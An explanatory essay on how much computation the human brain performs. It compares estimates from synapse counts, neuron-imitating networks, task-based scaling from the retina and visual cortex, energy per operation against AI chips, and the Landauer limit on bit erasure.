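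Carlsmith explains the logic with an analogy. Someone who wants to build a brick bridge has seen only one bridge, made of steel. By studying it, they work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough to replace the steel, but a better design might need only half as many. They also haven't found the number of bricks "equivalent" to the steel bridge, because that phrase has no clear meaning. Similarly, 10^15 FLOP/s could be enough to perform the brain's tasks without being the minimum.

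"Tasks" here means producing suitable outputs from given inputs, such as writing a program from a description within an hour. This definition leaves out consciousness and personal identity, so a computer could meet the standard whether or not it had experiences.

Researchers can still reproduce little of what nervous systems do, which is one reason to treat these estimates with caution. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists mapped their connections in 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. A lack of FLOP/s doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, though, so the failure is stronger evidence of missing knowledge than of how much computation a brain needs.

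### A neuron that took a deep network to imitate

The best-known evidence for a much higher figure comes from *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2023) trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a single cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond. The neuron was a detailed computer simulation, since nobody can record all the inputs to a living one. A network needed five to eight layers of artificial neurons to match it.

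Using a 2020 draft of this research, Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer version performs about 10 million multiplications and 10 million additions for each millisecond of the neuron's activity. That is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. The total is a little above the level he thinks the brain is unlikely to need.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on the surrounding voltage and lasts unusually long. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed them from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. This suggests that the complexity is real and has an identifiable biological cause. It doesn't show that imitating the complete cell requires so much arithmetic, because there may be a smaller network that their search didn't find.

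*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a smaller model with a few slowly fading memories, loosely based on how a neuron accumulates input. On data from the same simulated cell, it passed the accuracy threshold for predicting spikes with about 53,000 parameters, compared with around 10 million for the earlier network. A version that grouped inputs into branches needed only about 8,000.

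If the arithmetic falls in proportion to the parameters, the 8,000-parameter version needs about 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s per neuron, or 1.6 × 10^18 for 10^11 neurons, which is less than a thousandth of the earlier estimate. Even this total is probably too high, because about 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small cells with few synapses. For the cortex's 19 billion neurons alone, the figure is 3 × 10^17, three times the top of Carlsmith's range. A living neuron may do things that the simulated one does not, which would raise the figure. Still, a better program closed most of the gap with Carlsmith's range in a few years.

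### Counting messages instead of arithmetic

Large computers often spend more time moving data than calculating with it. In *Brain performance in TEPS*, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, therefore compares brains and computers by how fast they communicate internally. The unit is traversed edges per second (TEPS). In the standard test, a computer searches a huge random network of points joined by lines, called edges, and its score is the number of edges it follows per second.

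A brain can't run the TEPS (traversed edges per second) benchmark, but it is a network, so AI Impacts estimates its score by counting the signals its synapses pass on each second. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the brain would score between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. Sequoia, the best supercomputer of 2014, scored 2.3 × 10^13, near the bottom of that range. In *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, Grace (2015) expected hardware that matched the brain on this measure to cost $100 an hour within seven to fourteen years.

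AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* converts the result into floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Eight supercomputers each followed about 1.9 billion graph edges per second for every trillion FLOP/s they could perform. If the same ratio held for brains, a human brain's performance would be equivalent to 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

The communication measure seems to be a less independent check on estimates of the brain's arithmetic than AI Impacts suggests. An edge traversed in the brain is a synaptic event, so the calculation starts with the same product of synapses and spikes as the mechanistic method. The conversion then assigns each event about 530 FLOPs, a number that comes entirely from how engineers balanced processors and wiring in eight machines. The TEPS figure is more useful without the conversion, as a guide to the internal traffic a computer would have to handle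 to simulate every spike.

### Operations per joule

Dividing the brain's operations per second by its power use of 20 watts gives its operations per joule. Recent estimates vary widely. Olin-Ammentorp gives 3.5 × 10^12 to 3.5 × 10^13, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15, so the two ranges do not overlap.

Olin-Ammentorp counts each synaptic event as one operation. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.7 spikes a second, the brain performs 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 operations a second. Sharma takes a range of 10^15 to 10^17 operations a second from earlier literature. Sharma explains that the low end counts only spikes crossing synapses, while higher figures add processing in dendrites, then slower chemical signals and glia.

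This explains most of the difference between the papers' high estimates, but not the difference between their low estimates, which both count synaptic events. To reach 10^15 synaptic events a second, the brain would need 10^15 synapses that each receive one spike a second, or 10^14 that each receive ten. Sharma's low estimate must therefore assume more synapses or faster firing than Olin-Ammentorp's.

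This choice determines whether brains or chips appear more efficient. Sharma gives the advertised peak of Nvidia's newest AI chip, the R200, as about 2.5 × 10^13 operations per joule with 4-bit numbers. That is near the top of Olin-Ammentorp's range for the brain but half of Sharma's lowest estimate for it. Sharma prefers to compare the brain with what AI hardware sustains in practice, about 10^12 operations per joule, which makes the brain 50 to 5,000 times more efficient. From this Sharma concludes that a 20-watt cortex outperforms hundreds or thousands of watts of AI hardware at the same kind of pattern recognition. But this would follow only if the brain and the chip needed the same number of operations for the task, which Sharma doesn't measure.

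### An exaflop on 20 watts

The widely repeated figure of 10^18 operations a second, or an exaflop, is much higher than most of these estimates. *The Human Brain Runs On 20 Watts Of Power* (Spalding, 2026) repeats it from Madhavan's article for NIST. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Nature-inspired computers are shockingly good at math*, the neuroscientist Brad Aimone calls hitting a tennis ball an "exascale-level" problem but doesn't explain how the operations were counted. Robots that play table tennis run on computers far smaller than an exascale machine.

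Madhavan's article uses 10^18, the top of a range of 10^15 to 10^18 that comes from other researchers' estimates listed in a 2008 report on brain emulation, not from measurements. One could reach 10^18 from synaptic events by assuming 10^15 synapses, one spike a second and 1,000 FLOPs per spike, or by updating all 10^15 synapses every millisecond at one FLOP each.

Some of the older high estimates also conflict with the brain's 20-watt power use. Nick Bostrom's 1998 estimate, which Carlsmith reviews, reaches 10^17 operations per second by assuming that signals cross each synapse about 100 times a second. By Lennie's figures, a cortex whose neurons fired that often would need about 700 watts by itself. An efficiency calculation therefore can't combine Bostrom's operation count with the 20-watt figure, which corresponds to a firing rate of less than one spike a second.

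The comparison with the Frontier supercomputer is also misleading because Frontier's exaflop consists of operations on 64-bit numbers, while a synapse's strength seems to hold about 5 bits. Chips that use shorter numbers perform far more operations per joule. At 10^15 operations per second, the bottom of Madhavan's range, the brain performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, which is 1,000 times as many as Frontier but only twice the R200's advertised peak.

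Live Science's *Intel unveils largest-ever AI 'neuromorphic computer' that mimics the human brain* reports that the Australian developers of DeepSouth, a computer that simulates spiking neurons, said its 228 trillion synaptic operations a second equalled the brain's rate. Frontier, which has also been said to match the brain, is rated at an exaflop, more than 4,000 times higher. The two claims are compatible only because they use "operation" to mean different things.

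| Source of the estimate | What counts as an operation | Operations per second | Operations per joule at 20 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olin-Ammentorp | One synaptic event | 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 | 3.5 × 10^12 to 3.5 × 10^13 |
| DeepSouth's developers | One synaptic event | 2.3 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^13 |
| Carlsmith | One FLOP in a program that does the brain's tasks | 10^13 to 10^17 | 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15 |
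| Sharma | From one synaptic event up to the processing within cells | 10^15 to 10^17 | 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 |
| AI Impacts | One FLOP, at about 530 per synaptic event | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^14 to 1.5 × 10^16 |
| NIST | Not stated | 10^18 | 5 × 10^16 |
| Beniaguev and colleagues, scaled up | One FLOP in a network that imitates each neuron | 2 × 10^21 | 10^20 |

The highest figure describes the computation needed for one way of imitating the brain, not arithmetic that the brain itself carries out. The brain couldn't do arithmetic at that rate, because the Landauer limit allows only about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule and an ordinary chip erases many bits in a single FLOP.

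### Whether the count depends on the description

Carlsmith warns that counting synapses and spikes could overestimate the brain's computation, and uses a computer chip to show how. Nvidia's V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at roughly 10^9 clock cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that imitating it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip's actual capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high.

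The investigator's mistake was to describe the chip at the level of transistors, when its designers had arranged them in groups to multiply numbers. Nobody knows the right level for the brain. In a locust neuron that helps the insect avoid collisions, the flow of ions seems to amount to a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition. A program that uses ten FLOPs to compute these every millisecond needs 10,000 FLOP/s, while simulating even one section of the cell with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations takes 1.2 million FLOP/s. Whole groups of neurons may allow a similar shortcut, since about ten variables can often describe the activity of thousands of neighbouring cells. But if the description is too coarse, the program will need little compute and fail at the task.

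The FLOP/s "equivalent" to a brain could mean several things, and Carlsmith finds a problem with each. It could mean the fewest FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks by any method, but we can't learn that by studying one brain, just as we can't learn the fewest bricks needed to build a bridge by studying one bridge. It could mean the FLOP/s used by a program that works as the brain does, but the number changes with how closely the program must match the brain. It could mean the FLOP/s used by the most efficient program that engineers or a training process could realistically find, but that depends on the engineers as well as the brain. Or it could mean a rating like the one on a chip's data sheet, but the brain has no such rating because nobody designed it to a specification.

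Some philosophers have argued that even whether an object computes depends on how someone describes it. Hilary Putnam made the case in *Representation and Reality* (1988). A rock's exact physical condition, for example, is always changing, so someone could divide seven minutes of its history into seven stretches and label them A, B, A, B, A, B, A. Under that labelling, the rock has run a simple program that alternates between two states, A and B. John Searle argued in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern among its moving molecules must have the same structure as the program. He concluded that computation is something observers assign to an object, not a physical property like mass. If so, an observer could describe a brain as performing any number of operations.

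The usual reply is that Putnam's labels describe only what happened, not what would have happened with different input. WordStar has to respond correctly to whichever key the user presses, but nothing about the wall corresponds to pressing a different key. David Chalmers developed this reply in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) and also required each part of a program's state to correspond to a separate part of the object. Very few objects meet both conditions for any complicated program.

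In *Physical Computation* (2015), Gualtiero Piccinini adds that a computer must have the function of turning inputs into outputs according to a rule that doesn't depend on what the inputs are made of. Brains plausibly have such a function, while walls and storms don't. This matters for estimates based on the computation needed to imitate the brain. Meteorologists need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but the hurricane isn't doing the supercomputer's arithmetic and couldn't do its other work. Carlsmith similarly notes that a neuron may not be able to do everything that the deep network imitating it can.

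These replies give good reason to say that brains compute and rocks don't, but they don't establish how many operations a brain performs. When a chip multiplies two numbers, engineers count one FLOP, although hundreds or thousands of logic gates may switch and counting those switches would be equally correct. Engineers agree to use the FLOP because every processor they compare can perform it, but that agreement doesn't cover the brain. Piccinini and the physicist Sonya Bahar argued in 2013 that neural signals are neither strings of digits, like a computer's, nor the smoothly varying quantities of an analog machine. If they are right, the brain performs no FLOPs in the literal sense.

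An engineer can use an estimate in FLOP/s to plan how large a computer is needed to imitate the brain in a particular way. But describing the brain in more detail would raise the estimate, and a more efficient program would lower it.

### The fewest operations a task needs

One way to avoid this dependence would be to fix both the task and the basic operation, then find the fewest operations that any method could use. A brain or a chip could then be rated as a percentage of the best possible performance. Mathematicians know such minimums for a few simple tasks, such as sorting a list by comparing pairs of items. For most tasks they know only the best method found so far. For example, the school method of multiplying two square tables of numbers takes eight times as many steps when the tables double in width. Since 1969, mathematicians have found methods whose number of steps grows more slowly,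 but they still don't know the slowest growth possible.

The gap between the best known method and the best possible one also matters in the debate about how much computation neurons do. Several experts told Carlsmith that neurons probably do fairly simple things, because each one takes in and sends out so few bits. He replied that a short input can require a lot of computation, as in factoring a large number or deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Factoring one number of about 800 bits took the equivalent of 900 years on a single processor core with the best available method, but a better method might need far less.

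Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who advised Carlsmith, expected the brain to do some tasks with close to the greatest possible efficiency, and to use most of its resources on them. If so, the FLOP/s needed to imitate the brain would be close to the minimum needed for those tasks. This can't yet be tested, because nobody has proven a minimum for a task that uses most of the brain, such as understanding a conversation.

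## What share of the brain one task uses

For tasks such as recognising speech or naming the objects in a photograph, engineers at least know how many operations their own programs use. What Carlsmith calls the functional method starts from such a program. It needs a machine that does something about as well as the brain does, and an estimate of the share of the brain that does the same thing. Then

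FLOP/s for the whole brain = the machine's FLOP/s at human speed ÷ the share of the brain.

If a program needs 10^12 FLOP/s to do the work of 1% of the brain, for example, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^14 FLOP/s. This method requires no theory of what a synapse or a neuron computes, so it could check the range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s from counting them. The main difficulty is estimating what share of the brain the task uses.

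### Scaling up from the retina

The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is one of the best understood circuits in the nervous system. About a million nerve fibres leave it, and each reports differences in brightness within one patch of the image, which amounts to detecting edges and motion. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, compared this with robot vision, where a program takes about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina processes about ten images a second, so

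10^6 fibres × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second.

By Moravec's figures the brain is 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

Size is only one way to scale up from the retina to the whole brain. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, uses about 4,000 times as much energy, weighs 4,000 to 100,000 times as much and has 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. The range for weight is wide because one source puts the retina at 0.02 grams and another at 0.4 grams. Depending on the ratio used, Carlsmith gets 10^12 to 10^15 from the same starting figure. Moravec's earlier calculation, which *Robot Predictions Evolution* recounts, used the number of neurons and gave 10^13. Moravec later argued for size because retinal neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders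 Sandberg, who studies brain emulation, replied that the two tissues differ too much in structure to scale by size, and preferred to count neurons.

The starting figure is also uncertain. The retina also adapts to changes in light, signals where a moving object is about to be and suppresses vision while the eyes jump from one point to another. More recent neural networks are designed to predict every spike that the retina's output cells send. From two of these networks, Carlsmith estimates 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up Carlsmith's estimate gives between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. He gives these totals little weight, because the networks may be much larger than the job requires. One of the networks would use about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict 2,500 cells' responses to a black-and-white image 50 pixels wide. Some programs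 that name the main object in a colour picture 224 pixels wide need only half as much computation to process ten pictures a second.

Moravec also checked the result against chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves at a speed equal to about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would make the two figures agree. But nobody had measured that share. A tenth would have given 3 × 10^13 for the brain, and a thousandth 3 × 10^15. Chess programs have also improved so much that a phone now plays better than Deep Blue did, with far less computing. Repeating the calculation with a modern program would therefore give a lower estimate for the same brain.

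### Drexler's lower bound on the share

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Eric Drexler applies the method to several tasks and tries to rely on only a very rough estimate of each task's share. He defines "immediate neural activity" as the brain activity that could be serving tasks at a given moment, excluding the formation of long-term memories. A task's share is the activity a neural system would need to do exactly what the machine does, divided by the activity of the whole brain at that moment.

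Drexler's simplest example is speech transcription. Deep Speech 2, a program from the Chinese company Baidu, transcribed English and Mandarin nearly as well as people or better, and needs about 10^9 FLOP/s to transcribe one speaker in real time. Drexler supposes that the areas that handle sound and word meaning make up at least 1% of the brain, and that transcription would use a tenth of them. Transcription would then use 0.1% of the brain, which puts the whole brain at about 10^12 FLOP/s.

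| Task | Machine's FLOP/s at human speed | Drexler's share of the brain | FLOP/s for the brain | Share at which the brain would come to 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | 10^9 | 0.1% | 10^12 | 0.0001% |
| Labelling ten images a second | 10^10 | 0.1% | 10^13 | 0.001% |
| Translating a sentence a second | 10^11 | 1% | 10^13 | 0.01% |

The argument depends on the last column. In 2017 a machine capable of about 10^15 FLOP/s cost $150,000. The brain would have more raw capacity than this machine only if transcribing speech took less than a millionth of the brain's activity, or about what 86,000 average neurons produce. Drexler finds that implausibly little, and says the same of the other tasks. He concludes that such a machine probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw capacity. If his argument is right, the conclusion holds whether transcription takes 0.1% of the brain or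 0.01%, because both are above the 0.0001% threshold.

Drexler estimated the share from the volume of the relevant cortex rather than from measured activity, and for early vision he considered any share from 0.1% to 10% defensible. Brain scans can't easily provide a better number. A hard task raises the brain's energy use by about 5%, but that increase isn't the task's share, because the task may also rely on activity that was going on before it began.

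### The visual cortex, worked through

Carlsmith does the calculation for vision and allows for what the machine gets wrong. He starts with EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The right category is among its top five guesses about 95% of the time, which makes it about as accurate as a person. It uses 10^9 FLOPs per picture, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so the program needs 10^10 FLOP/s to match that rate.

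That test makes the program look better than it is. People can recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of object, as well as particular objects such as their own mug, and they cope better with odd angles and backgrounds. The performance of image-recognition programs fell by 40 to 45% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that removes many of the regularities in older tests. In one experiment, though, programs identified ordinary pictures, shown for a fifth of a second, more accurately than people did. A later program called BiT-L did better on ObjectNet and uses about 100 times as much arithmetic as EfficientNet-B2. Carlsmith therefore multiplies by 100, which brings the estimate of the machine's computation to 10^12 FLOP/s.

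For the share, he takes the visual cortex to have 1 to 10 billion neurons, or about 1 to 10% of the brain's total. He then guesses that it devotes 1% of its capacity to naming objects while it is doing so. That is 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain, and the result is

10^12 ÷ 0.001 = 10^15 FLOP/s, or

10^12 ÷ 0.0001 = 10^16 FLOP/s.

His low and high estimates change both guesses. The high estimate uses only the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes.

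| Estimate | Allowance for human quality | Machine's FLOP/s | Part of the cortex that does the task | Share of the brain | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 times | 10^11 | 10% of the visual cortex | 0.1 to 1% | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 100 times | 10^12 | 1% of the visual cortex | 0.01 to 0.1% | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 1,000 times | 10^13 | 1% of V1 | 0.003 to 0.03% | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

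The highest estimate is 30,000 times the lowest, although both use the same program and the same measured amount of computation. The allowance for quality accounts for a factor of about 100, and the share of the brain for about 300. Carlsmith says that he basically pulled the factor of 1,000 "out of thin air". Choosing a different program would also change the estimate. EfficientDet-D7, which finds and labels each object in a picture rather than labelling the whole picture, uses 300 times as many FLOPs per picture as EfficientNet-B2.

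Drexler also started from 10^10 FLOP/s and 1% of the visual cortex, but his estimate for the whole brain was 10^13 FLOP/s. Most of the difference from Carlsmith's estimate comes from Drexler making no allowance for quality. The rest comes from how they measured the visual cortex's share of the brain. Drexler used volume, which gave more than 10%, while Carlsmith used the number of neurons. The share is smaller by neurons because most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume.

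The middle estimate falls inside the range from counting synapses and spikes, but that range is so wide that loose guesses could easily have landed in it. Carlsmith treats the agreement as weak evidence that the range isn't far too low, and he bases his preferred figure of 10^15 FLOP/s mainly on the count of synapses and spikes. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts that figure as the benchmark for how much computing a human-like mind would take.

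### Whether there is a share to find

These calculations all assume that a definite part of the brain's activity does the same task as the machine. But neurons often serve several purposes at once. In one set of recordings that Carlsmith cites, the same neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice represented both the pictures on a screen and the animal's own movements. In another, the response of neurons there to a landmark depended on where the mouse seemed to think it was in a virtual corridor. *A Standardized Nonvisual Behavioral Event Is Broadcasted Homogeneously across Cortical Visual Areas* reports that 47% of the neurons recorded in the visual cortex of mice were active when the animals fidgeted.

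A visual task also involves much more than the visual cortex. The review *Multiregion neuronal activity* describes an experiment in which neurons in nearly all of 42 brain regions responded during such a task. *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex* tracked the spread of activity in mice that had to turn a wheel in response to an image. The primary visual cortex became active after about 47 milliseconds and the frontal cortex after 98. If the mouse was about to move, activity then spread widely across both halves of the cortex.

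The mixing may be weaker in people. Talluri, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements*, found very little of it in macaque monkeys. In mice, it also varies by brain area. Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, analysed more than 50,000 neurons and found stronger movement signals in areas closer to the nerves that control muscles. Still, the image in front of a monkey doesn't account for most of the activity in its V1. In a 307-neuron study that Carlsmith cites, the image explained more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of the neurons, and an average of 28% in those.

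One could try to divide up each neuron's activity instead of the neurons themselves. Fidgeting in mice did not change how neurons responded to images, so the two signals may add together. Carlsmith makes a rough estimate of this kind from the monkey data. Images explain 28% of the variation in the activity of half of the neurons, and networks trained to recognise objects can predict about half of that, so 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5 gives 7% of V1's activity. But predicting a neuron's activity isn't the same as performing its computation. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording pointed out to him that one simple fact about a computer can account for half the variation in its transistors' activity.

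Shared neurons would complicate the estimate even if researchers knew what every neuron did. Suppose a region has 100 million neurons, of which 60 million detect edges, 20 million use the edges to name objects, and 20 million use them to guide the hand. If the animal no longer had to name objects, the region could shrink by 20%. But a region that only named objects would need 80 million neurons, because it would still have to detect edges. A machine that names objects has to detect edges too, so the share to divide by is 80%, even though the shares of the two jobs then add up to 160%. Drexler's definition gives 80% because it includes everything a neural system would need for the machine's task alone, but no such system exists to measure.

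The brain may not perform the machine's task at all. A classifier attaches a label to a still picture. Primates constantly move their eyes to choose what to look at next, and *Active gaze behavior organizes V1 activity in freely-moving marmosets* argues that experiments on animals with their heads held still probably miss some of the processing involved. The visual cortex also fills in gaps in an object's motion, keeps learning, and helps represent a space the animal can move through.

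Carlsmith illustrates the problem by asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Both help move a load, but a horse's legs also balance, climb and kick, and no part of them does what a wheel does. Carlsmith isn't sure it makes sense to say even that the fraction is at least a millionth, because the fraction may not be a meaningful quantity at all. That would be a more serious problem for Drexler's argument than uncertainty about the numbers, since a lower bound on the share of the brain a task uses is useless if there is no such share.

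### Why the answer depends on the task

The amount of brain activity a task takes is also a poor guide to how much computation it requires. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers, which can have up to ten digits each, takes a person a lot of mental effort but takes a computer only one FLOP. Suppose the person needs five minutes and uses a tenth of the brain. A machine working at that speed needs 1/300 FLOP/s, so the functional method estimates the whole brain's computation at 0.03 FLOP/s. Moravec similarly rated people's ability at general-purpose calculation at less than one instruction per second.

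One method can give both 0.03 and 10^16 because its error depends on the task. Suppose the brain has a fixed capacity of C FLOP/s and a task uses a share s of it. Let w be the arithmetic the machine's program needs divided by the arithmetic the brain's own way of doing the task would need. The machine then needs w × s × C FLOP/s, and dividing by s gives w × C instead of C. For multiplication, w is tiny because the brain uses billions of neurons in a roundabout way to do what a small circuit does directly. For seeing, w could be close to 1 or well above it.

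Ege Erdil, writing for the research group Epoch AI, tries to explain Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers could do formal reasoning well long before they could match people's perception and movement. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they didn't match people at picking out each cat in a photograph until the 2010s. Moravec's explanation was that perception and movement are older skills, so natural selection has had longer to improve them. Erdil adds that, for selection to improve a skill much, being better at it must also have made a large difference to survival or reproduction. Sight and movement meet both conditions, while written arithmetic meets neither. Basic communication is old, but he argues that being good at it brought little advantage while other members of the species were bad at it.

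On this account, people misjudge which tasks are hard because they go by how much people's abilities differ. Some mathematicians may produce ten times as much research as others, so mathematics looks difficult. Skills that natural selection has strongly shaped vary much less from person to person, so they look easy. Erdil calls this account speculative, and it assumes that better designs were available for evolution to find.

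If the account is right, it is also the best defence of the functional method. Evolution had a very long time to make vision efficient, so a vision program is unlikely to need much less arithmetic than the brain's own method would. If w is at least 1, dividing the machine's arithmetic by the share gives a figure at least as large as the brain's capacity, so even a rough estimate of the share sets an upper bound. Relatedly, Carlsmith says that spotting predators and food is a better test of the brain's potential than board games or long multiplication.

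Such a bound can rule out extreme values. If the brain were equivalent to 10^21 FLOP/s, a classifier that used 10^12 FLOP/s would correspond to at most a billionth of it, or about 86 neurons. Yet networks trained to label images can predict about half of the explainable variation in the firing of many neurons in several parts of the monkey visual cortex. Researchers have also used such networks to design images that make some of those neurons fire faster than any natural image does. A program with that much in common with the visual cortex seems unlikely to do the work of only 86 neurons. This evidence is also a partial answer to the wheelbarrow objection, because studying a wheel doesn't help predict how a horse's muscles will contract.

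The defence doesn't supply a lower bound. If vision programs use 1,000 times as much computation as the brain for the same work, then an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s from vision means the brain's capacity is really 10^12 FLOP/s. Erdil thinks the brain does have better algorithms than AI for some skills. He estimates the brain's capacity from its synapses at 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s, and argues that leading AI systems already use at least as much computation and far more data, so they would outperform people at everything if their algorithms were also as good as the brain's.

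## Distance from the physical limits of computation

Counting synapses and scaling up from programs both depend on guesses about how the brain works. A physical limit applies regardless, and it could also define 100% efficiency. The usual choice is the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961.

### The heat of erasing a bit

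Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0 without checking which. The cell could have been in either of two states before the reset but can be in only one afterwards. The laws of physics never turn two different states of the world into the same state, so the difference must survive in the motion of the surrounding atoms.

Entropy measures how many states a system could be in. If there are W of them, all equally likely, the entropy is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The reset lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, explains the last step in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), notes made for Carlsmith's investigation. Temperature is the price, in energy, of adding entropy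 to something. At temperature T, erasing a bit therefore releases at least

E = kT ln 2.

At the body's temperature of 310 kelvin, the Landauer limit for erasing one bit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Cold weather doesn't lower the limit, because the brain gives off its heat to the blood and skull, and the limit depends on their temperature.

For half a century, the heat released by erasing data was too small to measure. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) reports the first successful measurement. Physicists used a laser to create two neighbouring wells, trapped a tiny bead in them and tracked it as it moved between them.

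The limit applies to erasing information, which computing doesn't always require. Someone who adds 3 and 4 and keeps only the 7 has lost information, because 7 could also be 2 plus 5. Someone who keeps the 3 as well can work back to the 4, so the limit requires no heat. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* describes how, in 1973, Charles Bennett began studying algorithms with more of these reversible steps. Riedel says making a large computation reversible takes modest extra memory and at worst two or three times as long. Reversible hardware is much harder to build. Michael Frank, a specialist whom Carlsmith quotes, says it would make today's best devices look as crude as stone tablets.

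### The brain and AI chips against the limit

If erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, the brain's 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. At 10^14 synaptic events a second, each event uses 2 × 10^-13 joules, roughly 70 million times that minimum. For rates from 10^13 to 10^15 events a second, the multiple falls from 700 million to 7 million.

An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts to perform 989 trillion FLOP/s, which is 7 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP, or about 250 million times the limit at room temperature. The newer R200 has an advertised peak of 2.5 × 10^13 operations per joule, so each operation uses 14 million times the limit. The brain is therefore closer to the limit per operation than the H100 but further from it than the R200.

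However, neither a FLOP nor a synaptic event is a single bit erasure. A FLOP takes in two numbers and leaves one, so with n-bit numbers it loses at least n bits unless the computer saves an input. The circuit also erases intermediate results. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the most efficient of the usual digital designs erases 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers. Applying this estimate to the chips gives a rough figure for the energy used per erasure.

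| Operation | Joules per operation | Multiple of the limit, per operation | Bits erased | Multiple of the limit, per erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017), 16-bit | 3 × 10^-12 | 1 billion | 2,048 | 500,000 |
| H100 (2022), 16-bit | 7 × 10^-13 | 250 million | 2,048 | 120,000 |
| R200 (2026), 4-bit | 4 × 10^-14 | 14 million | 128 | 110,000 |
| Synaptic event | 2 × 10^-13 | 70 million | Unknown | Unknown |

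The R200 uses an eighteenth of the H100's energy per operation, but nearly all of that saving comes from using shorter numbers, which have fewer bits to erase. The energy per erasure falls by only about a tenth. The count of erasures is approximate, since many FLOPs are additions, which erase fewer bits than multiplications. Carlsmith's figure for digital computers is 100,000 to a million times the limit per erasure.

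Nobody knows how many bits a synaptic event erases. It could be one, if all that matters is whether a spike arrived, or hundreds, if the synapse does something like a multiplication. Some of the brain's 20 watts also keeps cells alive, but the calculation attributes that power to synaptic events.

### Using the limit as a ceiling

Carlsmith's "limit method" uses the 7 × 10^21 erasures per second to cap the FLOP/s that a computer would need to match the brain. If the brain did ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, each FLOP would erase at least eight bits, so 20 watts would support at most 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If each FLOP took 512 erasures, as in a real 8-bit multiplier, the cap would drop to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

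The brain may not do arithmetic, though, so the method also has to assume that a computer needs at most one FLOP to reproduce what the brain achieves with each erasure. Physics doesn't guarantee this, as factoring shows. Two prime numbers have only one product, and that product has only one pair of prime factors, so finding the factors loses no information and in principle requires no erasures. Yet a conventional computer needs an enormous number of FLOPs to factor a large number. If the brain computed reversibly, it could do a lot of computation with few erasures, and a computer might need more FLOPs than the ceiling to match it.

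Riedel and another physicist, Jared Kaplan, still think the premise is very likely true. Riedel argues that the brain must discard a great deal of information. When someone throws a rock at a person's head, trillions of photons from the rock reach the eye, and the brain has to reduce them to a choice between dodging left and dodging right. Kaplan adds that computing systems seldom do much with a bit before they erase it. Paul Christiano was less sure that erasing is the natural way to compute. He told Carlsmith that brains might have relied on reversible mechanisms from the start if evolution had them available.

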